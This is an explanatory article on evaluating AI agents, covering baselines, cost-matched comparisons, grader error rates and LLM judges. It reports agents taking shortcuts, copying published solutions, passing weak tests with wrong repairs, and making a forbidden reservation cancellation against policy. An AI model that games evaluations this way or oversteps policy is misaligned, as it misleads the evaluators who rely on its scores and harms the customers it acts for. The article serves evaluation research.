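PFDelta shows why one baseline may not be enough. Its models estimate the voltages and flows in an electricity grid, and Claude's original run there produced the largest gain in the main experiment, 64.4%. But Zhong and colleagues point out that the grids are small enough for a Newton-Raphson solver, a textbook method that improves an estimate step by step, to find the exact solution. The test didn't measure speed, so an agent that called the solver would have had a near-perfect score. This was a gap in the scoring, because the benchmark's purpose is to get accurate answers quickly. For a later experiment,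 the researchers moved to a much larger grid and penalised slow answers.

### One call, or many calls for the same money

Language models give different answers on different attempts, so a system that gets more attempts can usually score higher. AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. The difference in score between a cheap system and an expensive one may therefore be due more to their budgets than to their designs.

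Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Agents That Matter* how much this had distorted research on programming agents. They reran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent can run, and a separate set of tests grades the final program. All three agents handle a failed example test in elaborate ways. LDB debugs the program step by step, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes a critique of its failed attempt before trying again.

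They compared these with three baselines that do none of this. "Retry" asks the same model again, up to five times in all, until a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The results are averages of five runs:

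| System | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming scored as well as LDB and cost less than half as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming, and both LATS and Reflexion scored lower than a single call to GPT-4. But a version of LDB that used a cheaper model for debugging solved 91.0% of the problems and cost $2.19, slightly less than either retrying strategy.

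The models behind these figures are long out of date, and HumanEval was easy even for them, as the scores show. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and reflection might help on harder work such as SWE-bench. In the journal version, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) added that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, outperformed GPT-4o with retrying and reflection even at equal computing cost. Extra reasoning could therefore justify its cost, at least when a developer had trained the model to do it.

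The case for comparing systems at equal cost has held up better. The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that *EarlyEval* (2026) uses to estimate the price of testing, now records the dollar cost of each run. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software design, plots 23 agents by score and cost. Agents with higher scores tended to cost more, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447 out of 1 at its maximum effort setting and 0.274 at a lower one that cost a tenth as much. Someone who tested a new harness at maximum effort against an old one at the lower setting could mistake the effect of the setting for an improvement in the harness.

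To match costs, an evaluator measures how much the agent costs per task. If it costs three dollars and one model call costs 25 cents, the baseline gets 12 calls per task. Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring cost in dollars for anyone deciding what to buy. Prices change, so a researcher who wants a lasting comparison should also publish how much text each system processed.

Developing an agent also costs money. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues paid for a one-time search that found shorter prompts. These cut running costs by 41 to 53%, but the savings covered the cost of the search only after about 1,350 tasks.

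### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker identifies any correct answer. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so allowing three attempts raises the success rate from 40% to 78.4%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If a model scores 40% because it always solves the same four tasks in ten and never solves the other six, it still scores 40% with three tries. Most models fall between these two cases, so an evaluator should run the repeated calls rather than calculate the result from a single-call score.

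The checker matters even more. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in five. Out of 100 attempts, 40 are right and accepted, and 12 of the 60 wrong ones are accepted too. An accepted answer is therefore right 40 times in 52, or about 77% of the time. In general, if p is the chance of a right answer and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.77$$

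The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. More tries make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but don't make the accepted answer any better:

| Tries allowed | Right, perfect checker | Right, imperfect checker | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 12.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 68.4% | 20.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
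| No limit | 100% | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0% |

Every answer in the fourth column is a plausible error that passed a check. With one try, the system reports failure on 48% of tasks and returns a wrong answer on 12%. With unlimited tries, it never reports failure and returns a wrong answer on 23%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude more generally, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that a weaker model cannot catch up with a stronger one, however many tries it gets, if the stronger model's single answer is right more often than the weaker model's accepted answers. In the example above, the weaker model could never catch up with a model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt.

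They tested this on HumanEval by generating at least 200 programs per problem with each model. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were really correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

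Retrying gets worse when tasks differ in difficulty. Take 100 easy tasks that a model solves 90% of the time and 100 hard ones that it solves 10% of the time, with the same checker. The first try yields 100 right answers and 20 accepted wrong ones. Nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, so the second try adds about 14 right answers and 13 accepted wrong ones, and the third adds 6 right and 9 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two tries, even if further tries are free. Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in their data. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted. Wrong answers built up much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

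Escalation's low score has the same cause. Some wrong programs from the cheap models passed the example tests, so those problems never reached GPT-4, and escalation scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

Stroebl and Kapoor, who both worked on *AI Agents That Matter*, say the new results weaken its support for retrying as a way to raise accuracy. Retrying is still a good baseline. If the accuracy it can reach is limited, an elaborate agent that can't beat it looks even worse. But the baseline must use a checker that would be available in real work, such as the example tests. If it can retry until the grader accepts an answer, wrong answers that the grader misses will count as successes, and its score will be too high.

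### Weak baselines and tuned baselines

Researchers can make almost any agent look good by picking a weak baseline. They may do this unintentionally, for example by spending months on the agent and an afternoon on the baseline's prompt. The opposite also happens when someone who wants to show that agents are overrated tunes the baseline to the test or runs the agents with poor settings.

Kapoor and colleagues were open to the second suspicion, and their precautions are worth copying. They kept the settings in the original code for LDB and Reflexion, and asked the developers of LATS for theirs. They also tried a combination of LDB and GPT-4 that the original paper had not tested, and it was the best elaborate agent in the comparison. To check that the newer models hadn't been trained on the problems, they repeated everything with versions from June 2023. Warming then solved 90.6% for $3.88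 and LDB 91.2% for $9.31, so the conclusion held. Plain retrying reached 92.0% in the main experiment without a temperature schedule like warming's, which could have been chosen to suit these 164 problems.

A comparison is fair when the agent and the baseline get the same information, the same development tasks and similar amounts of tuning, and are then scored on held-out tasks. The simplest baselines, such as an agent that does nothing, need little of this care because they have nothing to tune. Graders need baselines too, starting with an evaluator that applies a single rule.

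### When nobody knows what to compare with

The last baseline, a person with ordinary tools, is often the hardest to obtain. Zhong and colleagues had no human baseline because they could not get the right experts for long enough.

Companies that already use agents have a similar problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in a pilot in 2025. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Every question was optional, so these percentages may be based on far fewer than 86 answers.

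Interviews with 20 teams suggest one reason is that the old way of working was often a mixture of people, ageing software and documents, so there was no single system to run side by side with the agent. This was the case at one company whose agent took over part of its HR work.

Among respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis covers only agents that reached a pilot or went into use. It would leave out a company that tried an agent and went back to its old software before the pilot stage.

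The teams that did compare commonly measured the time from start to finish. Plausible errors make an agent look good on this measure, because a wrong answer that nobody questions takes no longer than a right one. A company without a clear baseline can keep sending a random share of its cases through the old process. It can then compare the old process as a whole with the new one by having the same reviewers check both sets of results, without knowing which is which, and counting the hours spent on corrections.

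## How often is an automatic grader wrong?

Most benchmarks for agents use graders that run no language model. These graders run unit tests, look for a required piece of text in the agent's answer (string matching), or check the final files or database against a reference (state comparison). Each type can pass a wrong result and fail a right one:

| Grader | A wrong result passes | A right result fails |
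|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A repaired curve-fitting function still crashes when only one of its two inputs has missing values, and no test tries that case | The task describes one fault in a function, but the tests also check two other faults |
| String matching | The shop's agent writes "I can't refund the 54.04 dollars", which contains the required "54.04" | The agent writes "54 dollars and 4 cents" |
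| State comparison | The agent edits the right file and deletes another, but the grader checks only the edited file | Two flights suit the customer equally well, and the agent books the one that isn't in the reference |

The unit-test examples are real SWE-bench tasks. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the curve-fitting repair, and OpenAI found the task with the two extra faults. The other four examples are simple illustrations.

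Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into a checklist for people who design benchmarks. The items include whether a string comparison handles the word "not" and whether the reference includes every acceptable end state. Of the ten benchmarks they audited, seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. They chose popular benchmarks, so the same proportions may not hold for others.

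The resulting errors could be large. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and a grader compares each program's output with that of a correct program run on the same random numbers. The grader varied the numbers but never the size of the arrays or their layout in memory, so it passed programs that worked for only one size and layout. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, had the opposite problem. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that one agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause.

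They also repaired CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known weaknesses. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. They found a second fault after agents kept passing another kind of attack in trial runs. The agents could contact a server directly when they were supposed to make the website do so, and closing this route lowered success rates by 10 points.

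### Trying a grader on known answers

Planted errors and near misses can also show how often an existing grader is wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) did this for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. A program made variants of the list of actions in each reference solution. The grader should fail the near misses, which left out one action or changed one value slightly, and pass the variants that added a harmless extra look-up.

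The grader judged every variant correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others it accepted at least one near miss, and it caught only 53% of the near misses on those tasks on average. The remaining 24 are all airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison. The grader never rejected a harmless variant, but the harmless variants only added a look-up, which is a very mild change. A task with two acceptable flights would be a harder test.

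Zhang and colleagues also damaged correct solutions to tasks in Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, for example by cutting off the last tenth of a file. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged versions. Some of the damage may have been harmless, so some of those acceptances may have been correct.

Even a careful state comparison depends on the tools that changed the state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares benchmark tools' descriptions with what their code does. One τ²-bench tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its description says that the line must be active, but the check for this is disabled in the code. In a trial, the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. The researchers built 1,120 episodes around the fault, and the grader rewarded the mistaken top-up every time.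 The grader also failed a repaired version of the tool that refused the top-up. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, so it is unclear whether it has changed any published score.

They found a more serious case in MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the software replies that the request "executed successfully", but no code makes the change, so an agent that looked up the record afterwards would find the old values. The designers described this simplification in their paper but did not include it in the agent's instructions. The grader then relies on the request and the reply, so the score shows whether an agent can write a correct request.

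### Software repairs

Yu and colleagues looked for wrong repairs that SWE-bench had passed. They used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then ran these on the reference repair and on the agents' repairs. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing repairs for those tasks, and 92 were wrong. The researchers also fixed the program that reads test results from a log, because it sometimes read other text as the name of a test. Together, the extra tests and the fixed program exposed 169 wrong repairs in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks.

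The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite, though most of those on Lite moved only one place. An Amazon agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. The 345 wrong repairs are a lower limit, because the method only works on tasks that at least one agent appeared to solve and the new tests don't cover every possible error.

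OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified looked mainly for the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests demanded a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for features that the task didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. Faults were most likely to turn up in these 138 tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500.

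A smaller check found far fewer wrongly rejected repairs. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review code changes ("PRs", or pull requests) proposed by AI agents. Among repairs that had failed the tests, the maintainers found valid ones for only one of 27 tasks. The sample was small, and METR did not specifically select tasks that models usually fail. A faulty test also doesn't cause a wrongful rejection when the repair is wrong anyway.

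The maintainers spent most of their time reviewing repairs that had passed the tests, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. Their decisions were noisy. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs they reviewed, although the projects had merged all of them. After adjusting for this, METR still found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests, and that the automatic scores were 24 points higher than the maintainers' scores. Some of the rejections were about code quality, so the gap can include repairs that work. Those rejections show that the grader was wrong only if the score is supposed to mean that a project would accept the repair, rather than that the repair works.

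### How OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a review of the benchmark. An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

AI agents then investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clarifies a vague instruction. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They had to form their own opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before using the filter's analysis. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI put the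 figure at about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the real share could be higher.

Most of the broken tasks could fail a correct answer, because the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. The main fault in the others was tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. These tasks made up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting them leaves about 23 to 25% of the benchmark where a correct answer could fail. That is close to the 15 to 24% of tasks judged unsolvable in an independent audit of the whole set, described in the online discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*.

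If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this, and access to the answers may explain more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

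GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. An overly strict test can therefore favour a model that has seen the answer over one that works out a valid solution.

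### Failed computer tasks

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 public records of agents that had failed at tasks on websites or in desktop software. Two language models independently labelled every record, using the screenshots and the agent's actions. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the records, including every one the models disagreed on. For these 104, the researchers used the human labels and took a majority vote where the groups differed.

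The review found that 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3%, were wrong verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in 7 the task was broken:

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
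| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

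The samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks. The reviewers also differed on the 104 shared records, where the share that each model or human group considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, the two models found only about half as many successes that the grader had missed. Dong and colleagues did not look at passes, so their audit can't show how often these graders accept wrong results.

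### Right results by the wrong route

A grader can judge the result correctly and still give a misleading score, because some tasks allow shortcuts. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. A language model looked for signs that an agent had used a shortcut, and the researchers' software checked each finding against the logs, the submitted work and the grader's output. They found evidence of shortcuts in 66.7% of the tasks in one benchmark, AutoLab. For example, a task may ask the agent to discover a solution when the best one is already public. An agent that reproduces the published solution earns full marks for a correct solution it didn't discover.

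Shao and colleagues compared scores with and without the shortcut where they could, and found that it added between 0.45 and 1.00 to a score out of 1. These figures show how much a shortcut can add, but they are not an average for the benchmarks. An evaluator won't find shortcuts by counting the grader's wrong verdicts.

### What grading errors do to a score

Two numbers describe how well a pass-or-fail grader works. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of right results that it passes. Specificity, Sp, is the share of wrong results that it fails. If an agent gets a share p of the tasks right, the grader correctly passes p × Se of all the tasks. It also passes some of the wrong results, which adds (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The observed score s is therefore

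$$s = p \times Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 tasks right, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It passes 36 of the 40 right results and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so the agent scores 48%. A better agent that gets 50 right scores 45 + 10 = 55%. The true gap between them is 10 points, but the scores differ by only 7. If both agents face the same error rates, the general relation is

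$$s_B - s_A = (p_B - p_A)(Se + Sp - 1)$$

Here the last factor is 0.7. The grader shrinks the gap but keeps the agents in the right order.

The ranking can reverse if the weaker agent's errors are more plausible. Suppose the grader catches only 60% of the weaker agent's errors but still catches 80% of the better agent's. The weaker agent now scores 36 + 24 = 60%, ahead of the better agent's 55%. With these numbers, the ranking reverses whenever the grader catches less than about 68% of the weaker agent's errors. Yu and colleagues' leaderboard shows a mild version of this effect, because the weak tests had helped Amazon's agent more than they helped devlo.

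As an agent improves, a larger share of its recorded failures are grader errors, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. In the first example, the grader fails 52 tasks, and 4 of those results (about 8%) were right. If the agent improves until it gets 80 tasks right, the same grader fails 8 right results and 16 wrong ones, so a third of the recorded failures are now grader errors. This is one reason to expect many faulty tests among the tasks that a strong model still fails.

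### Correcting a score from a hand-labelled sample

An evaluator who knows both error rates can turn the formula round to estimate the true success rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{s + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for graders that use a language model, but the algebra is the same for any pass-or-fail grader. A score of 48% gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.40, the true success rate.

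To estimate the error rates, people label a random sample of episodes as right or wrong without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose they label 80 episodes right and 120 wrong, and the grader passed 72 of the right ones and failed 96 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity is then 72/80, or 0.9, and its specificity is 96/120, or 0.8. The sample has to include both passes and failures, so neither Yu and colleagues' review of passes nor Dong and colleagues' review of failures could supply both rates.

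These rates are only estimates, which makes the corrected score less precise. If n is the number of other episodes that the grader scored, and the labelled sample has m₁ right results and m₀ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}$$

With 500 scored episodes and the 200 labels above, the standard error of the corrected score is 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%. The uncorrected score has a much narrower interval, from 44% to 52%, but it doesn't contain the true value of 40%. With only 50 labels in the same proportions, the corrected interval would run from about 24% to 56%.

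The correction works badly when the grader is weak. If sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the observed score becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a success rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. With the grader in the main example, an agent that scored 15% would have an estimated success rate of −7%.

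Using one agent's error rates to correct another agent's score can be worse than making no correction. The weaker agent scored 60% because the grader missed so many of its errors. Correcting this score with the better agent's specificity of 0.8 gives an estimate of 57%, against 50% for the better agent, so the weaker agent's false lead grows from 5 points to 7. Using the weaker agent's own specificity of 0.6 gives the correct 40%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data from a model-based grader. On a set of biology questions, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one look worse, with apparently high confidence.

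Labeling some passes and some failures from every agent is safer. The evaluator can then estimate an agent's true success rate by multiplying the pass rate by the share of passes that are really right, and adding the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that are really right. In the main example this gives 0.48 × 36/48 + 0.52 × 4/52 = 0.40. This method never divides by a small number and can't produce a negative result, but each new agent needs its own labels. It also assumes the labels are correct, and the evidence from METR's maintainers and Dong and colleagues' reviewers shows that this can be optimistic. Having two people label the same episodes at least shows how often they disagree.

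## Can a language model judge an agent's work?

To grade an episode with an LLM judge, an evaluator prompts a language model with the customer's request, the conversation and the tool calls, and instructs it to decide whether the agent succeeded. The model returns a pass or a fail, usually with a short reason.

A shop that gets thousands of new requests a day has no reference answers for them, and it can't pay people to read every conversation. A language model judge needs only the record of the conversation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments that use such a judge. A judge can also accept a correct answer that string matching would reject. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that named the right national park in a full sentence but failed because the grader accepted only the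 exact text "Acadia National Park".

### The cancelled reservation

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether a language model judge can replace a benchmark's own grader. Two models each attempted 90 airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench three times with each of four versions of the harness, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Three of the four versions added safety checks.

In one of them, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy allows cancellations only under certain conditions, and nothing in the conversation shows that this booking meets them, so the agent should refuse. Instead it calls the tool `cancel_reservation`, and the database records the cancellation. The conversation ends politely, and the customer's request has apparently been fulfilled.

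Im scored every episode in four ways:

| Evaluator | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's grader | The final database and the agent's actions, compared with the reference answer |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | The conversation and the tool calls |
| Same judge with the policy | The conversation, the tool calls and the policy document |
| Two-fact rule | Whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one |

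The benchmark's grader failed the episode with the cancelled reservation because the database no longer matched the reference, but the judge passed it. The two-fact rule, which doesn't use a language model, labelled it a "premature commitment", meaning that the agent changed the database when the task called for no change. The rule also fails an episode if a required change never happens. It passes everything else, including a change with the wrong contents.

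The judge graded each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of episodes. Its high reliability doesn't establish construct validity. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that the grader failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes the grader failed, and failed only 17 that the grader passed.

### What people thought of the same episodes

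The benchmark's grader could have been wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They separately judged whether the agent handled the request correctly or properly refused it, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise. They then met to settle their disagreements.

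The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with their final answers, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last row is a minimal baseline that answers "yes" every time:

| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's grader | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Two-fact rule | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| LLM judge | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Same judge with the policy | 62% | 67% | 60% |
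| Always "yes" | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The judge did barely better than the baseline on the task and commitment questions, and no evaluator beat the baseline on policy. The two people agreed on only 74% of episodes on policy, even after a meeting to clarify the criterion.

The sample included 11 forbidden changes like the cancelled reservation. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Its software had shortened long conversations, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts and added two stronger models:

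| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong commitments caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's grader | 0 | 40 | 9 |

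GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that people considered correct on all three questions. A company that used it this way would send most of its good work for review.

The sample is very small. GPT-5.6 Sol caught five of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 77%. The rule was certain to catch all 11 because it flags every change that the task didn't call for. Im counted an episode as a forbidden change only if the agent had made such a change and people judged the commitment wrong.

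A fairer comparison includes wrong commitments of all kinds. Of these 53, the rule caught 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. In most of the cases the rule missed, the agent made a necessary change but got its contents or timing wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol also raised more false alarms, and neither method clearly agreed with people more often overall.

The rule also relies on the benchmark's reference answers to determine whether a task calls for a change, and a deployed service doesn't have these. Im suggests that a company could specify which types of request call for a change. That would work for a question about baggage limits, which should never alter a booking. It wouldn't settle the case of the cancelled reservation, because cancellation is allowed for some bookings and forbidden for others. For that, the airline would have to write its cancellation conditions as code.

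### Why the evaluators disagree

The judge's record included the call to `cancel_reservation` but not the airline's policy, so the judge couldn't determine that the cancellation wasn't allowed. The benchmark's grader had the correct end state for comparison.

In one of Im's safety checks, a language model had to approve each change before the agent made it, but the harness gave that model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one shop episode, the order's status came at character 950, so the model couldn't confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. The harness then ended the episode, and the LLM judge passed it too.

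Missing information isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini had the policy and still passed all 11 forbidden changes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested whether five judges could tell false successes from real ones in τ²-bench conversations. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification didn't improve its score.

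The judges appeared to rely on confident wording. They rated conversations containing words such as "successfully" as more complete, regardless of what had happened in the database, and rated admissions of failure lower than false claims of success. A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on new tasks. If people could review only 10% of episodes, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's. However, about half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on shop ones, or vice versa. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

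A more direct remedy is to check the application itself. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the exact state of the software agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge working from the agent's record agreed on 95. *VeriCUA* (2026) lets a model inspect the application and decline to give a verdict. On a set of phone tasks, it wrongly passed 7.7% of failed attempts, while a judge that used a vision model passed 15.4%. Part of the improvement may come from the 18% of cases in which it declined, since these count as fails.

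### Judges on web tasks

Lù and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons between judges and people. They tested 12 judges against expert labels for 1,302 trajectories from agents on five web benchmarks. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories each judge passed were failures.

In one example, a customer asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped without buying it. The judge passed the episode and wrote that the agent had "purchased" the cereal. In another case, the agent opened the wrong product page but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description.

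The benchmarks' own graders had the opposite problem. Their precision was 84%, but they passed only 56% of the attempts that experts considered successful, while the judge with the highest precision passed 83%. Neither method was reliable for ranking agents. On WebArena, experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42% and Qwen2.5-VL 33%, but both the benchmark's grader and a GPT-4o judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

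These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer designs have done better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes its criteria from the task alone, before it processes the agent's work, so that it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and separately checks for side effects, such as an unrequested item in the cart. On two sets of labelled web tasks, it passed only 1% and 8% of the failed attempts, but it also rejected about 31% of the successful ones in each set.

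Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 attempts that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful, and judged eight of them to be failures under their own guidelines. Some of the difference between published results may therefore come from how each team defines success.

### Where judges do well

Judges do better when told exactly what to look for. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani et al., 2026) used GPT-4.1 as a judge on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where Im found it lenient. The judge checked the agent's work against "grading notes", short statements of what the agent should do in each task, one note at a time. It agreed closely with people, scoring from 0.71 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

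The notes are probably the main reason for the difference, and they contain the kind of reference information that a deployed service lacks. The samples were also tiny, with nine or ten episodes per agent, and the researchers counted a case as agreement whenever the human reviewer found it ambiguous. They acknowledge that their judge can't detect a database change that leaves no trace in the record.

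*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on narrow questions about research agents, such as whether an agent had used a code interpreter to add up points. The judge's answers matched human answers 94 to 99% of the time. A judge that always answered "yes" couldn't have done this, because for one of the agents about half the correct answers were "no". The study covered only 20 tasks with 133 questions, but it suggests that judges are good at finding a specific event in a long record.

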